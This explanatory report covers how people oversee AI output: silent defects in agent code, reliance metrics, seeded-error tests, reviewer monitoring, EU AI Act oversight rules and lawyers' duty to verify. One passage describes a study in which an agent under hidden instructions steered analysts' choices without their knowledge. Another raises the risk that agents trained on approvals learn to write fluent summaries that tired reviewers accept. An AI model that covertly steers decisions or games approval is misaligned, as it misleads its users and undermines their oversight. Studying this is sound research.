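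| Check | Result with the defect | Exposes it? |
|---|---|---|
| Run the program again | Same figures, no error message | No |
| Compare the double-cover error rate with earlier samples | 30%, as expected | No |
| Test it on two ordinary claims, one drafted wrongly | 50%, as expected | No |
| Count the rows after matching | 1,100 instead of 1,000 | Yes |
| Test it on one wrong double-cover draft and one right ordinary draft | 67% instead of 50% | Yes |

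The second check would not reveal that every double-cover claim had been counted twice, because that mistake distorts only the total and leaves the error rate among those claims unchanged. The check is still tempting because it compares the output with something the analyst knows.

The mistake would raise the assessor's apparent break-even false override rate from 2.1% to 3.1%. Her actual false override rate is 3%, so the insurer would conclude that her review removes more errors than it adds, when the opposite is true.

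The analyst can design such tests by going through the requirements before reading the agent's code. For each requirement, she writes down a case that a likely misreading would get wrong, along with the right answer. Duplicates and boundaries are good places to start. Four of the six silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' study involved duplicates. In one task, the agent's code merged two classes when one ended exactly as the next began, and only one participant in 12 fixed it. The agent can write the tests, as long as the analyst understands what each one would reveal and what remains untested.

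### Choices with no right answer

The analyst could not use a test of this kind to decide whether the agent should have counted a draft as wrong if an assessor changed it, or only if a patient won an appeal. Both definitions are reasonable, and they may lead to different recommendations. People usually assume that experts still make such decisions when an agent does the rest of the work.

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a study that Anthropic published in October 2026, tested that assumption. Fifty professional analysts spent about an hour with Claude Code working out whether a paid advisory service had made farms in a fictional cooperative more productive. They then recommended whether to expand the service or discontinue it. On the way they had to make four decisions, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists with their options:

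| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare changes over time between farms (difference-in-differences) | Compare levels and adjust for differences between farms |
| Farms covered | Those that enrolled | The whole membership |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce |

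For each analyst, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour on each decision and on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had been told to take a side.

Across the four analytical decisions, analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have chosen it half the time, because a coin flip picked the agent's option regardless of its merits or what the analyst already thought. Without the coin flip, agreement would not show deference, since an analyst and an agent may both prefer difference-in-differences for good reasons. Measures such as the catch rate could not be used because these decisions had no right answer.

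Let *p₁* be the chance that an analyst chooses the first option when the agent favours it, and *p₂* the chance that she chooses it when the agent favours the other. The agent's influence is *p₁ − p₂*, and the share of decisions that match its side is

*½ + (p₁ − p₂)/2*

A share of 86% therefore means an influence of 72 percentage points, the figure reported in the trial. If no analyst picked an option merely to oppose the agent, the coin flip determined 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, analysts would have made the same choice however the coin landed, and half of those choices happened to match the agent's.

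Much of this influence came before the analysts had formed a view. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says the agent stated its side first in 77% of decisions. In 39%, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But analysts who had already taken a side also switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. The disagreement accounted for an estimated 53 percentage points of that, so only about 7% would have switched if the agent had agreed with them.

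When the researchers asked the analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. People who have been persuaded normally give the reasons that persuaded them without saying where they heard them, so this need not be concealment or self-deception. We can't tell from the trial which analysts were persuaded and which simply went along. Either way, an organisation won't learn from such a justification how much of the judgement was the analyst's.

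The agent's side on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. Its sides on the four earlier decisions, which were set by coin flips, mattered more. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, those four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

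The trial was small and used one task with invented data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but not farming, and nearly a third had no more than two years' experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, which weakens the protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. Such choices could not easily explain an effect of 72 points, but the smaller estimates deserve more caution.

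The most important limit is that the researchers told the agent to argue for one side. An agent that set out both options evenly might have had less influence. But agents also favor some options without being told to. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to take, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If several teams rely on the same agent, they may all reach the same conclusion because the agent made the same choices for each of them, and their agreement will look like independent confirmation.

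No single choice in the trial was wrong, so a reviewer looking for mistakes would find none, but she can still check whether the choices affect the conclusion. Four decisions with two options each give 16 possible analyses, and an agent can easily run them all. *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the cooperative's board wanted to know whether the service raised productivity by about 3–4%, and that each choice could move the estimate by several points. If 15 of the 16 analyses clear that threshold, the agent's preferences hardly matter, but if only eight do, someone has to decide what the board means by productivity before anyone can make a recommendation. This check covers only the choices somebody has noticed, so the analyst should ask the agent to list every decision it made and the strongest case for each alternative.

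### Approving actions and approving plans

Many agents ask for permission before they act, which lets a person intervene during the work, but it is less clear how often people do. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, an Anthropic study of millions of interactions with agents, found that users let Claude Code take every action without approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose as they gained experience. Over three months, the longest sessions (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

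gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026) reports that in data from Anthropic's developer interface, 80% of agents' actions with outside tools had some safeguard and 73% had some form of human involvement. These figures show that a person had a part in the process, but not that she examined the action. They also say little about work such as insurance, because software development accounted for nearly half of those actions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes.

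Approving each step is a poor way to supervise a long task. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that when a task takes dozens of actions, users sometimes stop paying attention to the approval requests. Claude Code therefore has a mode that lets the user review and edit the whole plan before the agent starts. Transluce's tool shows each step of a data analysis for approval before running it, then links each result to the calculation that produced it.

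An analyst can often catch hidden choices by reading the agent's plan. If the plan says "count a draft as wrong if an assessor changed it", the analyst can object before the agent spends two hours on that definition. But most silent defects won't show up in a plan. "Match each claim to the patient's policies" is a sensible step, and the double counting appears only when the program runs. The analyst needs to approve the plan and then test the result.

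*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long run. It recommends human decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive each action is, and fewer approvals for agents that have proved reliable. Under this approach, the insurer would let the agent read and analyse records freely but require approval before it changes a payment rule. Requiring fewer approvals for reliable agents saves effort where errors are least likely. But the remaining errors will be rare, and people are worst at catching rare errors, so a good record justifies dropping approvals for reversible actions more than for irreversible ones.

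### Proposals for keeping reviewers engaged

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. They add that if developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired users who accept any fluent summary may teach the agents to produce fluent summaries. They present this as a risk and give no data showing that it has happened.

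Some of their proposals make the user think before approving, for example by having her record her own decision first or answer a question such as what evidence would change her mind. Others limit what the agent may do without approval, or present related actions together for review. Organisations could train reviewers, monitor how they review, schedule breaks and rotate tasks. They could also choose reviewers who have the necessary expertise and do not benefit from approval, and drop targets that reward volume.

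Mitchell and colleagues draw most of these ideas from earlier research and tested none of them in the paper. The closest tests covered so far mostly involved single answers or simple monitoring tasks:

| Proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Record a decision before seeing the AI's | Fewer AI errors followed in two experiments, no protection in a third where the AI got steadily worse |
| Plant known errors | Students found more targets of the kind planted, but no more of other kinds |
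| Do the task regularly without automation | Operators monitored automation better afterwards |
| Train people to expect errors | Fewer wrong instructions followed in a flight simulation, after one kind of training |
| Watch for falling review times | Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent longer on silent defects they fixed |
| Watch whether people seek more evidence when stakes rise | No direct test, and the amount of checking was a poor guide in the same study |

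Mitchell and colleagues mark two of their proposals as new: tracking requests for evidence, and checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Dissanayake and colleagues' results suggest a change to the first. In both halves of their study, participants ran extra checks in more than 90% of the tasks with silent defects, so counting checks would have shown almost no difference between the halves. But in the second half, the checks were more often ones that could reveal the defect. An insurer that monitors its analysts should therefore look at which tests they ran rather than how many.

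Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has drawbacks. It is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers may use the data to judge performance. Once review time becomes a target, an analyst can leave a report open on her screen while she does something else.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine, they argue, returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed nearly twice as many silent defects after seeing which of their solutions had failed. The insurer could give its analysts similar feedback by having a colleague rebuild a few of the agent's results from the original records.

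## Test whether the review catches errors

By now the insurer has decided which drafts its assessors review, what they see beside each draft and when they see it. The evidence for those choices comes from other people doing other tasks, often with an AI that made far more errors than the insurer's. The insurer has to test its assessors on its own claims to find out whether they catch the system's errors.

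### Why the usual figures don't show it

The figure that is easiest to collect is how often reviewers accept the AI's output. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the rules on AI in New York's courts, describes a bar association report that tells legal aid organisations to track it. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate may mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. Here are four assessors who each review 1,000 drafts, 50 of them wrong:

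| Assessor | Drafts accepted | Errors corrected | Right decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects every error and changes nothing else | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Changes 50 drafts at random | 950 | 2 or 3 | 905 |
| Approves everything unread | 1,000 | 0 | 950 |
| Catches 40% of errors, wrongly changes 3% of right drafts | 951 or 952 | 20 | 941 or 942 |

The perfect assessor and the one who changes drafts at random have the same acceptance rate. Their overall accuracy differs, but by that measure the assessor who reads nothing ranks above the one who finds 20 errors. That ranking is fair if all errors do equal harm, but even then the insurer can't learn from overall accuracy whether anyone would notice a dangerous draft.

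*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows how a combined score can hide this. In its experiment, explanations raised the share of cases in which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, so there was no sign that explanations helped people catch more errors.

Asking assessors how much they trust the system is no better. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less. If the same holds for assessors, those who report the most trust may be the ones who check least.

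### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

When an assessor approves a correct draft, she may have judged it well, or she may have held the same view before she read it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish the two by having people answer alone, see the AI's advice and answer again. They then look only at cases where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both.

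*Relative AI reliance* is how often people move to a right answer when they were wrong and the AI was right:

*cases that end right ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the AI was right*

*Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a right answer when the AI was wrong:

*cases that end right ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the AI was wrong*

Suppose two assessors, Ines and Ruth, review the same 1,000 claims. As in earlier examples, each would get 100 wrong working alone, and the system gets 50 wrong, including 20 that each assessor would also get wrong.

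| First answer | Draft | Claims | Ines ends right | Ruth ends right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 870 | 870 | 870 |
| Wrong | Right | 80 | 72 | 56 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 6 | 22 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 948 | 948 |

Ines's relative AI reliance is 90% (72 of 80) and her relative self-reliance is 20% (6 of 30). Ruth's figures are 70% and 73%. Both reach the same accuracy, but Ruth corrects 22 of the system's 50 errors and Ines corrects only 6.

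The measures also help to explain a low catch rate. Ruth would have been right by herself on 30 of the 50 claims the system got wrong (60%), and she kept 73% of those right answers. Multiplying the two gives her catch rate of 44%. If she never gave way to a wrong draft, she would catch 60% of the errors. To catch more, she would need to know more about claims, rather than about AI. Occasionally, a draft may prompt a right answer that neither the reviewer nor the system had at first. Gor and colleagues report that quiz teams did this in 5.5% of the cases where both they and the AI had been wrong. Schemmer and colleagues' two measures don't count these cases.

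Reporting only one of the measures can mislead. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people accepted more right advice when explanations included examples than when they pointed to features of the case. But people shown examples also gave up more of their own right answers than people shown no explanation. Researchers who reported only relative AI reliance would have recommended the examples. No standard is settled either, as Raees and Papangelis found little research on whether such measures are valid across different kinds of work.

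### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

Ines and Ruth each initially disagree with the system on 110 claims. Ines ends up adopting the system's answer on 96 of them (87%) and Ruth on 64 (58%). To tell which of them relies too much on the system, the insurer needs to know how often each should have followed it.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, answer this by imagining a rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the person's answer and the AI's answer, knows how often each is right in such cases, and picks the one more likely to be right. Suppose she sees only the two answers and the kind of claim. Of the 110 disagreements, 25 are about double-cover claims, and the assessor is right in all of them. The other 85 are about ordinary claims, and the system is right in 80. She would side with the assessor on double-cover claims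 and with the system on the rest, so she would follow the system in 77% of the disagreements. She would get 25 claims wrong, 5 from the disagreements and 20 where both answers were wrong.

By that standard, Ines relies on the system too much and Ruth too little. Both make 52 errors, 27 more than the rational decision-maker. Guo and colleagues split such a shortfall into parts by asking how well the rational decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

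If the rational decision-maker had to follow the system 96 times, as Ines did, she would follow it on all 85 ordinary claims and 11 double-cover ones, and would make 36 errors. So 11 of Ines's 27 extra errors come from following the system too often, and 16 come from following it on the wrong claims. If the rational decision-maker had to follow it 64 times, as Ruth did, she would make about 43.5 errors. So about 18.5 of Ruth's extra errors come from following the system too rarely, and 8.5 come from following it on the wrong claims.

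In general, let *R* be the rational decision-maker's score, *R₀* the score of the better of the person and the AI alone, *Rᵐ* the rational score at the person's own level of reliance, and *B* the person's actual score. Then

*reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ)/(R − R₀)*

*discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B)/(R − R₀)*

Dividing each loss by *R − R₀* gives it as a share of what the person and the AI could have gained by working together. Here the possible gain is 25 claims, since the system alone makes 50 errors.

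| | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.44 | 0.64 | 1.08 |
| Ruth | 0.74 | 0.34 | 1.08 |

A total above 1 means the assessor does worse than the system alone. Ruth would gain most from learning how accurate the system is on ordinary claims. Ines needs to learn which claims it gets wrong, because telling her to trust it less in general would fix only the smaller part of her problem.

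Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed Bansal and colleagues' results on law-school admission questions. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

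In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even the rational decision-maker gained little from people's answers. No training or screen design could have made people and the AI together much better than the AI alone. An insurer should therefore estimate *R − R₀* before it blames its assessors.

*R* depends on how finely the analyst describes the cases, which is a weakness of the method. If the insurer could tell who was right in each disagreement, the benchmark would be 20 errors instead of 25. Guo and colleagues' main estimates are optimistic in this way, although a coarser version supported the same conclusions.

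### The seeded-error test

All these measures need wrong drafts, and a good system supplies few. The insurer can add some. A seeded error is a known wrong output that the tester places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. The purpose here is measurement rather than keeping reviewers alert. A sound test has six steps:

1. Draw the errors from the error profile, using the system's own past mistakes where possible. Include mistakes that specialists found in drafts that assessors had approved. The ones assessors caught are by definition catchable, and a test built only from them would flatter the review.
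2. Have two specialists establish the right answer to each claim separately, and drop any claim on which they can't agree.
3. Put the wrong drafts into the assessors' normal queue, each with a complete file, and have the software stop them before any payment or letter goes out.
4. Record each assessor's final decision. On a random half of the claims, also record her answer before she sees the draft.
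5. Have specialists recheck a random sample of real drafts, both approved and changed, to find how often assessors spoil right ones.
6. Report the catch rate and the false override rate for each kind of claim.

Assessors give their own answer before seeing the draft on only half the claims, because answering first changes the review. If they normally see the draft from the start, the half without first answers shows how well the normal review performs. The half with first answers provides the two measures of reliance, and comparing the halves shows whether answering first helps.

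Some of the planted errors should be omissions. Williams notes that a reader can check a misquoted source against the record, but nothing in a legal draft shows that a controlling case is missing. In the claims system, the draft might leave out a treatment listed on the invoice. An assessor who checks only what the draft contains will miss the omission.

Here are possible results for the assessor who catches 40% of errors, with 96 planted errors of each kind:

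| Kind of claim | Planted errors caught | Right drafts wrongly changed | Errors removed per 1,000 claims | Errors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double cover | 58 of 96 (60%) | 6% | 18 | 4 |
| All others | 10 of 96 (10%) | 2.8% | 2 | 25 |

Her review does a lot of good on the 100 double-cover claims and a lot of harm on the other 900, which an overall result would hide. The overall result would also be wrong unless the insurer weighted the two rows, because she caught 35% of the planted errors but would catch 40% of real ones, three fifths of which are on double-cover claims.

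The test works only for decisions that have a right answer. When two options are both defensible, the insurer can instead measure the AI's influence by randomly choosing which option the AI favours, as in the Anthropic trial with data analysts.

### How many errors to plant

If *c* is the catch rate and *m* the margin of error, the number of wrong drafts needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

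*n = 1.96² · c(1 − c)/m²*

For a catch rate near 50% and a margin of ten percentage points, this gives 96 errors. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many, or 384. With 30 errors, the margin is 18 points, so if the measured catch rate is 50%, the true rate could be from about one in three to two in three.

A system that errs in 2% of its drafts makes 96 errors in about 4,800 drafts, and specialists would have to work out the right answer for all 4,800 to find them. Planting errors avoids most of that work, but the insurer needs 96 for each result it wants to report. It would need 384 to report separately on four kinds of claim, and 96 per person to report on each assessor.

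The formula also assumes independent observations. If 12 assessors all see the same eight wrong drafts, the insurer has 96 decisions about only eight errors, and one unusually obvious draft affects 12 of the results. If decisions about the same draft have a correlation of 0.2, the 96 decisions provide only about as much information as 30 independent ones.

Measuring the false override rate requires a larger sample because small differences in it matter more. To show that an assessor's rate of 3% is above a break-even rate of 2.1%, specialists would have to recheck about 1,400 correct drafts. Even that estimate assumes the break-even rate is known, but it depends on the catch rate, which the test has measured only roughly.

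### How the test can mislead

People who know they are being tested may try harder. This may be one reason the radiologists described earlier missed fewer cancers in a special reading session than in normal screening. Cancers were also far more common in the session. A test on a single announced afternoon would have both problems, so it is better to tell assessors that planted drafts appear throughout the year, without saying when. This is also fairer than testing them in secret, and if it makes them more careful all year, the insurer benefits.

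Unrealistic planted errors, such as absurdly large payments, are easy to notice, so they make a review look better than it is. The insurer can check whether its planted errors are realistic by mixing them with real ones and asking an experienced assessor to tell them apart. If she does much better than chance, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

Making errors too common distorts a test more seriously. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they chose the hotel reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time. When participants had the right answer and the AI gave wrong advice, they kept their answer 72% of the time. That figure is valid for the experiment, but it can't be expected to hold for people who use the AI at its normal accuracy, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

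The insurer can limit this distortion by planting errors slowly. Adding ten wrong drafts to every 1,000 would raise the share of wrong drafts from 2% to about 3%. For the assessor in the earlier signal detection example, that would raise the measured catch rate only from 17% to 23%. One assessor who reviews 1,000 drafts a month would need almost ten months to see 96 planted errors. Ten assessors could together see that many in one month, which would give a result for the group.

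Rechecking a random sample of approved drafts, as in step 5, is the only part of the procedure that can find kinds of error missing from the error profile. If 3% of approved drafts are wrong, a sample of 300 will contain about nine wrong drafts. Any new kinds of error found in them should be added to the next test.

### Monitoring across reviewers

Some failures don't show up in any one person's work. Suppose an update raises the rate at which assessors disagree with the system from 11% to 15%. An assessor who records a first answer on 250 claims a month would see her disagreements rise from about 28 to 38. Chance typically moves that number by about five, so she could easily dismiss the increase. Across ten assessors, the number would rise from 275 to 375, while chance would typically move it by about 16, so the insurer could be almost certain that something had changed.

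Unfair treatment can be just as hard to see. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is only 75%. But a recruiter who sees ten men and ten women would see four men and three women selected, a difference of one person. With 1,000 of each, the difference would be 100 people. The ratio doesn't settle whether the gap is legally unfair, so someone would still have to decide that.

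The insurer should therefore track disagreements, overrides, review times and successful appeals, by kind of claim and by version of the system. A change in any of these can have more than one cause. If assessors change fewer drafts than last year, for example, the system may have improved or the assessors may have stopped looking. The catch rate on planted errors helps to distinguish the two. If overrides fell while the catch rate held steady, the system has probably improved, but if both fell, the review has probably got worse.

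A change in the system is a reason to repeat the whole test. Williams notes that a model's performance can shift even when its version name stays the same, and that in legal work a new ruling can make an unchanged tool wrong. A change in insurance rules could likewise make the claims system wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in recruitment, education and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must enable overseers to understand a system's "capacities and limitations", detect unexpected performance, and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the Act calls automation bias.

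As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and it names no other. They doubt that awareness is enough. Providers may treat the duty as met once they add a notice to the instructions, and the experiments on general warnings described earlier found weak and mixed effects. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the law should be read as demanding measures that make the bias less likely.

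They also find that the party with the duty doesn't control all the causes of automation bias. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the screen and the instructions. But the organisation using the system (the "deployer") controls people's workload, training and working conditions, which also affect automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think the two articles together can plausibly be read as making deployers responsible for awareness of automation bias too, as far as they control the causes.

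A requirement that names only one bias could encourage the opposite error. A provider could comply by making reviewers suspicious of everything, and the deployer and the people affected would be harmed when reviewers changed correct outputs. A test that reports these false overrides, as well as the errors reviewers catch, would reveal the problem.

Enforcement is difficult because one bad decision seldom proves automation bias. A reviewer who approves a wrong output may have checked it carefully and been mistaken. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of review, including logs and time stamps that might show decisions were made too fast. They suggest that the "gold standard" could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias, but expect lawmakers to be reluctant to require such costly tests. As a cheaper alternative, they suggest that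 technical standards could include a checklist based on current research.

A checklist is easier to complete, but it can record only that the arrangements exist. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act into guiding questions, because the Act gives providers limited practical guidance. They also found that a company building on someone else's language model may be unable to get the technical information needed to answer such questions. A seeded-error test avoids part of that problem because it requires only the system's outputs and the right answers.

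The high-risk duties do not apply yet. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

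Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendment changed little and only bought time. That time is useful to anyone who wants the standards to require tests of oversight.

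The insurer would have to find out whether its claims system counts as high-risk. Even if it doesn't, data protection law may apply. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even though a person formally makes that choice. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can still count as solely automated when a company complies with the AI Act's oversight rules. A company whose reviewers almost never correct a wrong output might therefore struggle to show that a person really decides.

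### A lawyer's duty to verify

Lawyers already have a duty to check AI output. Williams reports that one database lists more than 2,200 incidents of AI inventing material in legal cases. Since June 2026, judges in New York have been able to adopt a model rule for AI-assisted filings. Anyone who files such a document must understand the tool's "capabilities and limitations", "carefully review" the filing and ensure that it cites no invented cases, and the filer's signature certifies that the review took place.

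A policy that requires review doesn't show that the review catches errors. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed documents with invented material. Williams argues that courts and bar associations keep requiring policies, checklists and training in place of evidence, when nobody has measured how often the tools fail or how often reviewers notice.

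Williams reduces the duty to two rates that can be measured for a given tool and task. One is how often lawyers accept correct output, which is 100% minus the false override rate. The other is the catch rate, which is how often they catch incorrect output. A firm could measure both by planting errors in drafts based on closed cases. It could record results separately for invented cases, wrong page references and misstated rulings, because they are likely to differ. Williams cites a benchmark in which automated checkers reliably found cases that didn't exist but not wrong page references or misrepresented content. The checker that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but it also flagged more correct citations than incorrect ones.

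Suppose a firm's tool misstates the ruling in 4% of the cases it cites, and its lawyers catch half of those errors. Then 2% of citations are still wrong after review. If the errors are independent, a brief with 30 citations has a 45% chance of containing at least one misstated ruling. The usual careful review is not enough for this task, and the firm should have someone read every cited ruling. If its lawyers caught 98% of the errors, the chance would be about 2%, and the firm would have evidence that its reviews work.

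Measured catch rates could also clarify a vague rule. An American Bar Association ethics opinion allows lawyers to verify less when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying" on a tool's results, but it doesn't specify what testing is enough. A firm that knew its catch rate for each kind of error could at least state its basis. Someone would still have to decide what rate is acceptable, and no rate excuses filing an invented case. As Williams notes, one such citation in a filed brief is a different kind of failure from missing 5% of the relevant documents in a search.

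A large firm or an insurer has enough cases to run these tests, but a lawyer who works alone doesn't. Neither does someone who represents himself in court with a chatbot's help, though he must sign the same certificate. Williams therefore wants computer scientists and lawyers to build shared benchmarks and testing tools, as they did for the software that searches large document collections for evidence. A lawyer could learn from shared tests where a tool tends to fail, but she still wouldn't know how many of those failures she would notice.
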